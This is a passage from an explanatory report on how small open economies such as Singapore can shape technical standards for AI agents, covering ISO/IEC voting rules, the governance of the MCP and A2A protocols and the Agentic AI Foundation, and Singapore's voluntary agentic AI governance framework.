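# How small open economies influence technical standards for interoperating AI agents

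## How standards are made and what a small state can do about them

A technical standard is a published specification that different makers follow so that their products fit together or reach a known level of safety. Paper sizes, screw threads and shipping containers all have standards, and AI agents are a newer candidate for them. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps to reach a user's goal. Agents from different companies and countries can deal with one another only if those companies share rules for exchanging messages, proving identity and showing test results. Interoperability is the ability to work together without special arrangements.

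Large firms, most of them American, write many of the standards for AI agents, and the United States, the European Union and China have the most influence in the official standards bodies. Small trading countries have to accept the results, and how much they can shape a standard depends a good deal on what kind it is.

### One order between two agents

Suppose a café chain in Singapore tells its purchasing agent to buy 500 kilograms of coffee beans for at most S$9,000, delivered within three weeks. The agent finds an exporter in Vietnam that runs a sales agent of its own. The two agents exchange a quote and a counter-offer, settle on S$8,600, and the buyer's agent pays. No person reads the messages. For this to work, somebody must already have settled six things:

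1. Message format. The seller's software has to recognise which part of the request is the quantity, which the currency and which the delivery date.
2. Discovery. The buyer's agent needs a directory or a published description from which it can learn that the seller's agent exists, where to reach it and what it can do.
3. Identity. Each side needs proof that the other agent acts for the company whose name it gives.
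4. Authority to pay. The seller wants evidence that the café chain allowed this agent to spend S$8,600, and so does the bank that releases the money.
5. Evidence of testing. Either company may refuse to deal with an agent unless someone has tested it, for instance against messages written to trick it into overpaying. (Singapore's AI Verify programme is one attempt to supply evidence of this sort.)
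6. Liability. If the agent orders 5,000 kilograms by mistake, somebody must bear the loss, and the laws of the two countries may point to different people.

A protocol is a published set of rules for how two systems exchange messages. Protocols such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), which lets agents communicate with each other, mainly address the items near the top of this list. Liability is a matter for courts and legislatures.

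Message formats require wider agreement than test results, which matters to a small country. A message format is useless unless both sides use it, so whole markets tend to adopt the same one. Two governments, however, can decide between themselves whose test results to accept.

### De facto standards, formal standards and proof

*Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) describes four ways a specification becomes a standard. A public agency with sole authority may write it. Several agencies may write rival versions, and producers then settle on the one that opens the most attractive market. Private firms may compete in the same way, as happened with Microsoft Windows and the Blu-ray disc. Or a broad range of interested parties may cooperate in one organisation that everybody accepts as the proper forum. A specification becomes a de facto standard when most of the market uses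 it, and a formal standard when a recognised standards body adopts it under its voting or consensus rules.

For manufactured goods, the main formal standards bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), private organisations with national members. Together they accounted for about 80 per cent of international product standards when Büthe and Mattli wrote. ISO standards are voluntary, but a World Trade Organization agreement obliges member states to use international standards whenever possible as the technical basis for laws that affect market access. Text agreed in an ISO committee can therefore end up in the law of a country that sent nobody to the meetings.

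Formal standards are slow, though. Under the ISO/IEC Directives (2026), a project has 36 months to reach its final approval stage, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. Committees must cancel or convert a project that will finish so late that the market adopts something else. Three years is a long time in agent software, so de facto standards get a head start, and they may later become formal ones. ISO (2026) told its members in May that a new "adoption process" would replace the fast track and the transposition of publicly available specifications, the two older routes by which text written elsewhere could reach a ballot in the joint ISO/IEC committee for information technology.

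Buyers also need to know whether a product meets the standard. Conformity assessment establishes this through testing, inspection or certification, and it costs more when countries' requirements differ. In Büthe and Mattli's example, American and European regulators use different crash-test dummies, so an air bag maker has to go through at least two sets of tests. Some differences are accidents of history, but others protect domestic producers. In 1986 a Japanese product safety association adopted a ski standard that no foreign maker met, on the grounds that Japanese snow was different.

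Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's test results or labels as equal to their own. Small economies have a particular reason to want this, because a test costs the same however small the market is. Suppose, for illustration, that a test costs $50,000 and a supplier expects to earn $30,000 in a small market and $5 million in a large one. The supplier will pay for the large market's test but skip the small market unless the small country accepts that test's result. Mutual recognition also lets the small country's own exporters test at home and sell abroad.

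### Why small markets usually follow

A small open economy trades heavily but is too small to set world prices or, through its own demand, world standards. Singapore has about six million people, and its exports and imports of goods and services add up to roughly three times its annual output. Estonia has about 1.4 million people and trade of roughly one and a half times its output. Trade can exceed output because trade figures count the full value of goods that pass through a country, while output counts only the value added there.

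There is no agreed cut-off for "small". In *Small states, great power?*, Long (2017) notes that scholars have applied the term to Spain and Turkey as well as to island microstates, and he prefers to treat smallness as weakness relative to a particular partner. The Forum of Small States at the United Nations, which Singapore convenes, includes 108 countries with populations near or under 10 million (Lupel, Pitakdumrongkit and Ng, 2024, *Small States and the Multilateral System*).

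Why can't such a country simply write its own protocol and ask its firms to use it? The reason is what economists call a network effect: the value of a protocol to one user rises with the number of others who use it. A toy model makes the size of the problem visible. Let a firm's benefit be 10 times the share of its possible partners that it can reach, plus 1 if it uses the protocol it likes best. Let every partner be equally valuable, and let each use only one protocol. A local protocol that suits the firm perfectly but reaches 1 per cent of partners gives

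10 × 0.01 + 1 = 1.1,

and the common protocol, which the firm likes less but which reaches the other 99 per cent, gives

10 × 0.99 = 9.9.

The common protocol is worth far more to the firm, so the firm joins it. At a local share of 1 per cent, the firm would choose the local protocol only if its preference for that protocol were worth more than 9.8 instead of 1. Otherwise the local protocol would need a larger share. If its share is *s* and the common protocol has the rest, the firm stays local only when 10*s* + 1 is greater than 10(1 − *s*), which means a share above 45 per cent. No small economy starts near that share in a worldwide market.

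Most of a small state's chances lie in things the model leaves out, such as translation. Suppose a gateway converts messages in both directions between the two protocols and preserves a fraction *q* of the value of each connection. The local firm then gets 1.1 + 9.9*q* and the firm on the common protocol gets 9.9 + 0.1*q*. The local firm does better once *q* passes about 0.9, which requires a very good translator. A firm may also run both protocols if that is cheap enough.

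A small state can also have more influence than its population suggests when two protocols are nearly tied, if its government commits its ports, banks and public purchasing to one of them. If the rivals hold 52 and 48 per cent of the market, a firm that prefers the smaller one gets 5.8 from it and 5.2 from the larger, so it does not switch and the market has not tipped. Even then, a shift of one percentage point in market share changes the difference between what a firm gets from each protocol by only 0.2, which would sway only firms that were almost indifferent.

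Partners also differ in value. A Singapore shipping agent may do most of its business with a few dozen ports and banks, so a protocol that all of them use covers most of its business. The model also leaves out expectations. Firms choose a protocol according to what they expect others to choose next year, so an early and credible commitment can matter more than the number of current users.

### What one vote is worth

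Market size does not affect a country's voting power in the formal standards bodies. ISO and IEC develop information-technology standards through a joint committee, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 handles AI. Each country has one vote there, so Singapore has the same voting power as China.

Under the Directives in force since October 2026, a draft International Standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. P-members are the national bodies that have undertaken to participate actively in the committee. Other national bodies may also vote on the draft, but their votes count only towards the second condition. Abstentions and votes against without technical comments are not counted.

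The page for JTC 1's May plenary in São Paulo lists 25 P-members, including Singapore (JTC 1, 2026). If all 25 vote on a draft and nobody else does, it passes with six votes against (24 per cent) but fails with seven (28 per cent), even though the 18 votes in favour exceed the two-thirds requirement. Singapore's vote therefore changes the result only when the other 24 members split exactly 18 to 6 in favour. If they split 19 to 5, the draft passes however Singapore votes, and if they split 17 to 7, it fails.

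If each of the other 24 members votes yes independently with a probability of 95 per cent, the chance of an 18–6 split is about 0.08 per cent, or less than one ballot in a thousand. In a contested ballot, where that probability is 75 per cent, the chance rises to about 19 per cent. Votes from outside the committee can reduce the weight of each vote against. If ten further national bodies all vote yes, eight votes against out of 35 are less than a quarter, so a 17–8 split among the P-members is enough to pass the draft. Countries do not vote independently, however, and a bloc has far more influence than the sum of its members' individual chances of casting the deciding vote. When only the 25 P-members vote, any seven of them could stop a draft.

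Blocking a draft is a crude way to influence a standard, however, and most of the substance is settled long before the ballot. Any national body may propose a new project. It nominates the project leader and should supply a first working draft if it can, or at least an outline. In a committee of 17 or more P-members, the project goes ahead if two-thirds of those voting approve and at least five of those in favour nominate experts to work on it. A working group of experts then writes the text by consensus, and national bodies send in their main comments on the committee draft that follows. At the final vote, a country can vote yes, vote no or abstain, but it cannot make its yes conditional on a change, and the committee accepts no further technical changes. A country that wants to influence the wording therefore needs to act before the ballot, and two good engineers in the working group may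 be enough to write a paragraph that every other country votes on.

Taking part in a committee gives a country limited control over the outcome. The experts it appoints act in a personal capacity. Project leaders, convenors and chairs have to set their national position aside, and the chair has no vote. The committee's leadership judges whether consensus exists, so one country's sustained opposition is not a veto, and it matters who holds the offices. Kerry (2024) notes in *Small Yards, Big Tents* that representatives of EU member states hold a majority of secretariat positions in ISO and IEC. ISO lists the American national body, ANSI, as the secretariat of the AI subcommittee.

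### Three accounts of who decides

Political scientists disagree about what drives this procedure. To compare their theories, suppose Singapore proposes that every order one agent sends to another must include a field recording the spending limit a human approved.

Daniel Drezner argued in an essay for Cato Unbound (2007) that governments that regulate large markets "will establish the rules that other actors will follow". At the time he meant the United States and the European Union, but China now belongs on the list. Multinationals prefer to build one version of a product, so they build the one their biggest markets demand. In Drezner's view, agreement among the great powers is both necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. He would predict that the spending-limit field survives if all three want it, and that Singapore's sponsorship makes no difference. If the great powers disagree,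 he would expect rival versions, or a common text that nobody enforces.

The toy model above fits Drezner's argument, but the survey evidence that Büthe and Mattli collected does not. If market power decided outcomes, the American and European markets, which are about equal in size, should do about equally well, and their firms should be about equally content. In 2001 and 2002, Büthe and Mattli questioned standards managers in five manufacturing industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and received 1,385 usable replies. Most firms on both sides of the Atlantic expected standard-setting to keep moving to the international level, but 93 per cent of the European firms thought standards *should* be developed there first and foremost, against 52 per cent of the American ones. American firms also reported more often than European ones that the first proposals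 for new ISO and IEC standards differed from their existing practice.

Büthe and Mattli's explanation is how countries organise standard-setting at home. A European country usually has a single national standards body with a structure much like ISO's. That body tells firms about a proposal early and sends one agreed position back up. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations that treat such news as a commercial asset. Firms in the survey rated being involved, and being involved early, as by far the most important reason for success. The two scholars' later summary, *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), compares this with financial reporting, where American institutions fit the international body well and American interests tend to prevail. The relative size of the two economies is the same in both fields, so size alone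 cannot explain the difference.

On this account, Singapore's field has a fair chance if Singapore introduces it at the proposal stage, gives technical reasons and presents a single national position. This prediction is encouraging for a small, well-run state, but perhaps too optimistic. The survey covered industries such as steel and chemicals, and relied on firms' own explanations of their success. Of the five countries, only Sweden is small, and it can find allies in European regional bodies before a proposal reaches ISO. Singapore has no equivalent bodies. Experts come mostly from industry, and their employers pay for their travel and time, so a country with few large technology firms has few experts to send. Most importantly, the theory applies to bodies that everyone accepts as the one proper forum. Where a private firm owns the protocol, there may be no national delegation to speak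 through.

Long identifies three sources of power that small states can use in place of size. Particular-intrinsic power comes from something the state itself has that others need, such as Panama's canal or Qatar's gas. Derivative power comes from a relationship with a great power, which the small state persuades to act on its behalf. Collective power comes from coalitions and institutions of smaller states. A special resource gives leverage mainly on matters close to it, a great power may take up the cause and then change it, and coalitions are hard to hold together across many issues. Under Long's scheme, the spending-limit field should succeed if foreign firms need access to Singapore's port or banks badly enough to accept the condition, if an American agency adopts the idea as its own, or if enough other countries back it. The scheme is more a list of places to look than a rival to the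 other two theories, and its drawback is that almost any success can be fitted under one of the three headings afterwards. But it does rule out success for a small state with no special asset in the matter, no large sponsor and no coalition, however good its text.

The accounts differ most when a small state wants something that states with large markets do not already want. Drezner expects the small state to lose, while Büthe and Mattli expect it to win fairly often inside a formal standards body. Their theory does not extend that expectation to standards set elsewhere.

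### A test of influence

Telling these accounts apart requires knowing when a small state has actually had influence, which governments tend to claim too readily. Long starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Applied to standards, this means a state has influence when the text of a standard, or its adoption, differs from what it would have been without that state.

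Publishing a framework before anyone else does not meet this test, since others may have been about to write the same thing. Neither does attending or chairing a meeting. Making a rule compulsory at home changes adoption, but only in the state's own small share of the market, so the cases worth looking for are those where a state changed a standard's text or its adoption abroad.

Evidence of Singapore's influence will always be indirect, because nobody can observe what would have happened without Singapore. Long makes the same point about derivative power. The scholar has to show that the great power would not have taken the same course anyway, which usually means tracing the decision step by step. For a standard, the best evidence is a sequence of drafts. The evidence would be strong if the first draft lacked the spending-limit field, Singapore asked for it in a written comment, no other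 country or firm had asked, and the second draft included it in nearly the same words. The same sequence would show very little if a large payments company had put the field in its own protocol a year earlier. For adoption, researchers can compare firms that a state's agreement or label covers with similar firms that it does not.

The test can also miss real influence. If a delegation persuades a committee to leave out a harmful clause, the published standard does not show it, and the working documents that would record the argument can be read only with a login to ISO's website.

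## The agent protocols in use and who controls them

The two agent protocols with the widest backing began at American companies. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024, and Google published A2A in April 2025. The Linux Foundation, an American non-profit for shared software projects, now hosts both. In the coffee order, the café chain's agent would use MCP to consult the company's own systems and A2A to deal with the exporter's agent in Vietnam.

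### How an agent uses a tool through MCP

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) connection has a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application, and the protocol's documentation gives the coding assistant Claude Code as an example. A server is a program that offers tools, such as a stock database or a currency converter. The client is the part of the host that exchanges messages with the server.

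Suppose the café chain's agent has to check how much coffee is left before ordering more. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, the client first requests a list of tools from the stock server, and the language model picks one, such as a tool that looks up a product's stock. The client calls that tool with the product's name, and the server returns the quantity left. One MCP server for the database works with every application that has an MCP client, so nobody has to write new code for each pairing.

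The project rewrote the core of the protocol in July 2026. Client and server used to open a session with a handshake, which made it awkward to spread work over many copies of a server. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes, every request now carries the protocol version and the client's name and capabilities, so any copy can answer it. A tool can also pause partway through to request input. If the café chain wants a person to confirm large orders, the server asks for confirmation, and the client repeats the request with the person's answer attached. By then developers and their automated systems were downloading the main MCP software kits nearly half a billion times a month.

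This works well inside one company because the same IT department runs both ends, but it is harder between companies. With older web services, a developer registers an application with the service in advance, so each side can identify the other before they connect. MCP lets clients and servers connect without advance registration. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) explains that an attacker can exploit this by tricking a user into granting access.

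The July release closed some of the holes. Clients must now check which login service issued a response, and they may not reuse credentials from one login service at another. The project is also replacing automatic registration with a document in which the client's maker describes the client. These measures help a service identify the software calling it, but they do not show that the café chain allowed the software to spend S$8,600.

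### How one agent hands work to another through A2A

The exporter's agent is a different matter from a stock database, because it belongs to another company with its own interests. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, stresses that A2A treats the other agent as a closed box. The buyer's agent cannot see the seller's model, memory, tools or plans. It sees only a description of the agent and the progress of the job. The exchange runs as follows:

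1. The exporter publishes an agent card, a small machine-readable file, at a fixed address on its website. The card contains the agent's name and skills, the addresses at which it accepts messages and the way to log in.
2. The café chain's agent fetches the card and takes the first address on it whose message format it can handle.
3. It sends a message asking for a quote on 500 kilograms of beans within three weeks. The exporter's agent either answers at once or opens a task with its own ID.
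4. While the task is open, the exporter's agent reports its state. It may be working, or waiting for more input (the delivery port, perhaps), or waiting for authorisation. The buyer's agent can ask for news at intervals, hold a connection open, or leave an address for notifications.
5. The task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If it succeeds, the exporter's agent delivers the result as an "artifact", here a quote for S$8,600.

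A2A standardizes the structure of a message but leaves its contents fairly open. A message can hold text, a file, a link or structured data, but the protocol has no standard field for quantity or currency. The two companies must agree on a format for the order or rely on their language models to interpret it correctly.

The problem of finding the exporter is also only partly solved. An agent that already knows the exporter's website can fetch the card, but one looking for any good coffee supplier needs a catalogue. The A2A documentation recommends curated catalogues and leaves it to others to run them. API Evangelist (2026) built one that users can search by skill, tag and provider, but skills have no common vocabulary. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare points out that a skill is just a name with tags and examples, so matching a job to an agent still takes a language model or a hand-made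 table.

Fraud is a more serious problem, because a thief could copy a trusted exporter's card and change only the address, so that orders go to the thief. Version 1.0 of A2A, which the project froze in March 2026, lets the exporter sign the card cryptographically, and any later change makes the signature invalid. But a valid signature shows only that the holder of a certain key signed the card. The buyer still has to find out whether the key belongs to a real coffee exporter and whether that exporter deserves the order.

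A2A has a similar gap in authorisation. The exporter's agent can report that it is waiting for authorisation, but the report does not grant it. The credentials should travel by a separate route, since every agent along a chain could read any that passed through it. Payment needs another protocol alongside A2A, and Google Cloud and PayPal are developing one. The A2A project has an inspection tool and a test kit that check whether an agent's messages follow the rules, but an agent could pass every check and still be tricked by a seller's message into paying double for coffee.

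### Who can change MCP

On 9 December 2025, the Linux Foundation formed the Agentic AI Foundation as a home for agent software, and Anthropic handed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) over to it. OpenAI and the payments company Block each contributed a project (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The foundation's paying members do not vote on the MCP specification. The MCP governance document gives that power to a small group of individuals and reserves no places for companies. The developers who designed this arrangement wanted to "prevent capture by any single organization".

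Maintainers look after particular parts of the project. Core maintainers meet every two weeks and vote on changes to the specification. Two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. The document calls the lead role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", an old joke among open-source programmers that accurately describes the role's powers.

Both lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic, according to Nalley and Builder Daily (2026) respectively. Two of the six other core maintainers also work there, Paul Carleton according to Nalley and Peter Alexander according to the project's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update*. Clare Liguori works for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Nick Cooper for OpenAI, while Caitie McCaffrey came to the project from Microsoft and Kurtis Van Gent from Google.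 None of the eight is a government official or comes from a company based in a small economy.

Half the group therefore works for Anthropic, the founding company. Only a lead maintainer, and so only an Anthropic employee, can propose a change to the governance rules. Two-thirds of the core maintainers and the Linux Foundation's legal entity for the project must then approve it. If the lead maintainers count among the core maintainers, as the document implies, two-thirds means six votes out of eight. Anthropic's four employees would need two others to vote with them, and any three members could block a change.

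It is easier to propose changes to the specification itself. Model Context Protocol (2025) lets anyone submit a written proposal, which maintainers then decide whether to sponsor. An engineer at IMDA, the Singapore agency that writes the country's AI governance frameworks, could submit the spending-limit field imagined earlier without joining anything or paying a fee. The engineer would need a sponsor and then the core maintainers' support, and those above the core maintainers could still veto the proposal. A less intrusive option is an extension, an optional addition that doesn't change the core specification. The July release gave extensions a formal framework.

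Of the extensions adopted so far, AWS contributed one for long-running jobs. Another, which lets tools display forms and charts inside a chat, grew out of OpenAI's software and a community project called MCP-UI. Nalley reports that OpenAI and Anthropic developed the final version together and that ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code adopted it. MCP-UI is the encouraging case for a small state, because it shaped an extension by producing working software, without holding a seat. It also needed two of the largest AI companies to take it up, which is close to what Long calls derivative power.

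### Who can change A2A

Google transferred the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol to the Linux Foundation on 23 June 2025, with AWS, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as the other founding organisations. A March 2026 copy of the protocol's governance file reserves one seat on the Technical Steering Committee for each of these seven companies and an eighth for IBM. All eight companies are American except SAP, which is German.

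IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, a rival to A2A, merged into it in August 2025. IBM was not a founder of A2A, but its protocol gave it something to offer that the others wanted, which a small state's agency rarely has.

Each company has one vote. Half the members make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides, so three companies could pass a decision at a meeting of four. An electronic vote needs five of the eight. The meetings are meant to be open to the public, and anyone may contribute code or become a maintainer if the committee agrees. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* project page lists 1,289 contributors from 262 organisations. It does not break them down by country, so engineers in Singapore or Tallinn may well have written some of the code, but contributing code does not let them decide what goes into the next version.

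The governance file describes the present committee as a start-up arrangement and requires it to choose a permanent way to fill its seats, such as elections. The new method takes effect 18 months after the project began, which is 23 December 2026 if counted from Google's transfer, unless the committee picks another date. The present members decide whether to open any seats to election by contributors. If they do, a company from a small economy could win one by doing enough of the work.

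### What a government or a small country's firm can buy

A2A moved into the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, joining MCP. The foundation decides which new projects to accept and runs working groups on problems that its projects share, but it does not write either protocol. Under the foundation's fee schedule, organisations that do not already belong to the Linux Foundation pay between $5,000 and $20,000 more than those that do.

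| Level | Fee | Main rights |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (eight places, all taken) | $350,000 | Own seat on the Governing Board |
| Gold | $200,000 | Share in electing one board member |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | Working groups, including the possibility of chairing one |
| Associate (governments, universities, non-profits) | Free | May take part and propose working groups, but has no vote or board representation |

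The eight Platinum members are all American: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each also has a representative on the Technical Committee, which reviews new projects. Nalley, who chairs the board, works for AWS. Cornejo (2025) shared the foundation's website on a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) mailing list, and the day after the launch Melvin Carvalho wrote in the same thread that it "looks like a pay for access model".

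That is a fair description of the board but less fair of the specifications, since paying a fee doesn't secure a maintainer's role in MCP or a seat on A2A's committee. Money isn't really the obstacle for Singapore either. A port operator or a bank could easily afford Gold membership, but it would get only a share of one vote on a board that does not write the protocols.

Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the Agentic AI Foundation's membership has grown quickly, from under 40 organisations at the launch to more than 250. The foundation's February list of new members (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) includes a few from small economies, among them Infobip, a Croatian messaging company, at Gold level and ESET, a Slovak security company, at Silver. In January the Gold members' shared board seat went to Zhong Wu of Shopify, a Canadian company. Economics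 textbooks often use Canada as an example of a small open economy, but its population of about 40 million is far larger than Singapore's or Estonia's, and no board member comes from a country of their size.

Governments have joined the Agentic AI Foundation only as Associates. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) lists the US Army, two US national laboratories and the Australian state of New South Wales. Its August announcement, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026), lists South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute and CERN, the European physics laboratory. None of the three announcements lists a Singapore agency. Associate membership is free and allows members to propose working groups, so a Singapore agency has little reason to stay out, even without a vote.

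The working groups are probably the best way for small economies to gain influence. The foundation set up seven in February 2026, on subjects that include identity and trust, agentic commerce, and governance, risk and regulatory alignment. Members at every level may take part. The first chairs came from Platinum and Gold members, but Silver members are also eligible to chair under the fee schedule, and a company with fewer than 100 employees can join at that level for $10,000 even if it is new to the Linux Foundation. The groups can only make proposals to the board and the Technical Committee.

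### The official bodies

Governments have more standing in official standards work, and several bodies have taken up agents. They differ a good deal in whom they admit.

| Body | Who may take part | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), United States | Anyone may comment on its drafts | A US government agency |
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Any individual | Chairs whom the IETF's area directors appoint |
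| W3C community groups | Anyone who accepts the contributor terms | Chairs whom the participants choose |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies | The American national body, ANSI, as secretariat |
| ITU-T, the standards arm of the UN's telecommunication agency | Governments, and companies and universities that pay | Chairs whom an assembly of member states appoints |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European committee for AI | European national standards bodies | Danish Standards, which took on the secretariat in 2021 |
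| China's national committees | Organisations in China, including foreign-owned firms there | The Standardization Administration of China |

NIST's initiative on agent standards concentrates on security and identity and leaves the writing of protocols mainly to industry. Singapore can send comments like anyone else, but NIST decides what to do with them. Any influence Singapore gains this way is another example of Long's derivative power. If NIST recommended a spending-limit field, American firms would give it far more attention than they would give a Singapore document.

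The IETF, which writes many of the internet's basic standards, is open to individuals and has no national delegations. Both agent protocols already depend on its documents, MCP for its check on login services and A2A for its card signatures.

Before signing an agent card, a program must put the card's text into one exact form, which A2A does with the JSON Canonicalization Scheme. Its lead author was an independent developer in France, and a co-author worked for Spotify in Stockholm. They published it in 2020 as an independent submission, outside the IETF's working groups. Every signed agent card now relies on the work of two or three capable people who had no government backing. They could not have planned this, because A2A did not exist for another five years, and a government would struggle to reproduce such luck through policy.

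W3C community groups are just as open, but their publications are not W3C standards. To become a standard, a proposal has to move to a working group, and working groups consist mainly of people from fee-paying member organisations.

Arriving early with a draft would help Singapore less than usual in SC 42, because MCP and A2A are written elsewhere. If either protocol reached the joint committee through ISO's new adoption process, national bodies would judge a finished specification that much of the industry already used. A small country has more room to influence SC 42's work on how to test AI systems.

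China's committees are closed to foreign governments, and China is developing national standards for connecting agents. A small state that trades with both China and the United States would want to avoid two incompatible systems. So far, large Chinese firms are also using the American protocol, A2A. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps, and the messaging app WeChat is connecting to phone assistants in the same way. Huawei, Lenovo and Alibaba are Gold members of the foundation. On Drezner's account, a dispute between Washington and Beijing over agents would lead to rival versions. That could still happen, but at present companies in both countries have good commercial reasons to share one protocol.

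### Whether holding an office helps

Denmark has about as many people as Singapore, and its standards body took on the secretariat of JTC 21, the committee that writes Europe's AI standards. Once the European Commission has accepted one of these standards for use under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows it can presume that it meets the Act's corresponding requirements. JTC 21's standards can therefore shape products across a market of some 450 million people.

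A secretariat prepares the agenda, circulates drafts, organises ballots, keeps the timetable and nominates the chair. Holding the secretariat gives Danish Standards early knowledge of every proposal and some say over which disputes get time. It does not give Denmark extra votes, and the secretariat has to be neutral. The Commission decides which subjects it wants covered, and it can decline to give a finished standard legal effect. Evidence of Danish influence would be a clause that reads differently because a Dane ran the committee, and a good secretariat tries to avoid producing such clauses.

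Singapore could not follow Denmark into CEN and CENELEC, because only European countries' standards bodies can be members. It could bid for an ISO secretariat or offer someone to lead a working group there. For agent protocols, chairing one of the Agentic AI Foundation's working groups might be more useful, because the chair would work much more closely with the people who maintain MCP and A2A.

ITU-T offers a different route that suits countries too small to hold offices. Any member state can send a written contribution to a study group, so small island states could submit joint requirements. They might ask, for instance, that agents be able to handle a satellite link that drops out several times a day. Many governments would read the contribution, and it could well be included in an ITU-T recommendation. But the recommendation would be voluntary, so A2A's steering committee could ignore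 it.

This example also shows how hard it would be to claim credit. An A2A client can already disconnect and check on its task later, so an island state that requested this feature in 2027 would be requesting something that already existed. For a feature that A2A lacks, an engineer would also have to take the request to the A2A project, with working code. A2A's governance file allows the committee to appoint representatives to other standards communities, and the islands could write to them.

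### Whether the decisions are already made

A sceptic could say that small states have arrived too late, if being early matters as much as Büthe and Mattli found. A2A has a stable version, MCP has an enormous number of users, the Platinum places are full, and most of the people who can change the protocols' text work for a handful of American companies.

The sceptic is mostly right that small states cannot shape the basic message formats. A small state that tried to redesign the agent card in 2027 would be wasting its engineers' time. The same small groups keep changing the formats, for reasons that large users care about. Version 1.0 of A2A broke every program that read the previous version, and MCP dropped its sessions four months later. Change will also get harder as more companies depend on the protocols. MCP's maintainers now promise at least twelve months' notice before they remove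 a feature.

Neither protocol settles identity, authority or testing, and governments already run some of the missing pieces. A buyer who receives a signed agent card still can't tell whether the key belongs to a real company. A national company register could confirm this for every firm registered in the country, without any change to A2A. A bank regulator can likewise decide what evidence of a customer's consent its banks must see before an agent spends money. These powers apply only within the country, so it would still have to persuade foreign companies and banks to rely on its register and consent rules.

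A government register would also have competition. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, joined the foundation in May to promote agent identities that can be traced to a real organisation. Visa joined in August and wants a common infrastructure for agents that shop. Mazin Gilbert, the foundation's executive director, told Axios that companies "want the whole stack to be open", meaning every layer of agent software, not just one protocol. If the payment networks agree on their own way to recognise a trustworthy agent and most shops accept it, a government register that arrives two years later will have the same disadvantage as a local protocol with 1 per cent of the market.

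## Singapore's governance framework for AI agents

Singapore's main document on AI agents is a voluntary guide that IMDA wrote for companies that use them. IMDA did not design a protocol or choose one for the country. Any effect on interoperability comes through the companies that follow the guide, because they will be more selective about the outside agents they deal with and will want more proof from them.

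### From 2019 to version 1.5

Singapore published its first Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and a second edition a year later. Both addressed companies that used AI to make or support decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The 2020 edition covered internal governance, the level of human involvement in decisions, operations management and communication with the people affected. It included a matrix that helped a company decide how closely a person should supervise the system, based on how likely and how severe the company judged harm to be.

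A framework for generative AI followed in 2024. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's briefing *Launch of a new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes it as an expansion of the 2020 text. In Davos on 22 January 2026, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched a framework for agents. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), her ministry, MDDI, called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world, and an early text at least gives other governments something to copy.

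IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. The update added a case study from the American drug maker MSD that is more directly relevant to interoperability than any of the other case studies.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) groups its advice into four "dimensions". A company should assess the risks first and limit what the agent can reach. It should make particular people accountable and decide which actions need their approval. It should test the agent before use and monitor it afterwards. Finally, it should tell users what the agent can do and train the staff who rely on it.

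IMDA gives payments as an example of an irreversible action that should need a person's approval, but it also describes set-ups in which only payments above a chosen amount need it. The café chain could let its agent spend up to S$1,000 without approval and send the S$8,600 coffee order to a manager.

### Protocols by other people

IMDA counts protocols among the core components of an agent, alongside the model, its tools and its memory. It names MCP and A2A, as well as three commerce protocols from OpenAI, Google and Alipay. The Alipay protocol is linked to Singapore through Ant International, the company that runs the Alipay+ payment service, which has its headquarters there. But private companies wrote all five protocols, and IMDA does not propose one of its own.

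The framework advises companies on using protocols safely. They should use a standard protocol where one exists, such as a commerce protocol when an agent handles a payment. They should let agents connect only to MCP servers on an approved list, because a hostile server can contain code that steals data. They can also use MCP as a checkpoint to log each request and filter out sensitive information.

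IMDA suggests that agents communicate through structured fields instead of free text, so that one agent does not mistake a stray sentence from another for an instruction. This comes close to specifying what messages should contain, but IMDA did not propose any fields, though it could have included the spending limit imagined earlier. A2A does not define such fields for an order either, so the café chain and the exporter would still have to agree on them.

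GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, has treated these connections cautiously. When it gave its developers coding agents in October 2025, it barred them from using MCP. It then built a system that gave them access to approved servers, starting with one for the design tool Figma, and planned to extend the system gradually to other agencies.

Approved lists protect a company, but they also make open trade between agents harder. If the café chain applied the same policy to outside agents, its agent could not approach an unvetted exporter. MSD, a drug maker with 75,000 employees, is stricter. By default, it confines agents built into the software it buys to that supplier's own products, because suppliers may not have thoroughly tested actions across platforms and interoperability frameworks are "still nascent and maturing". This policy is sensible for a company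 like MSD, but it means that one of IMDA's model examples of good governance mostly does not let agents interoperate.

### Who an agent is and what it may do

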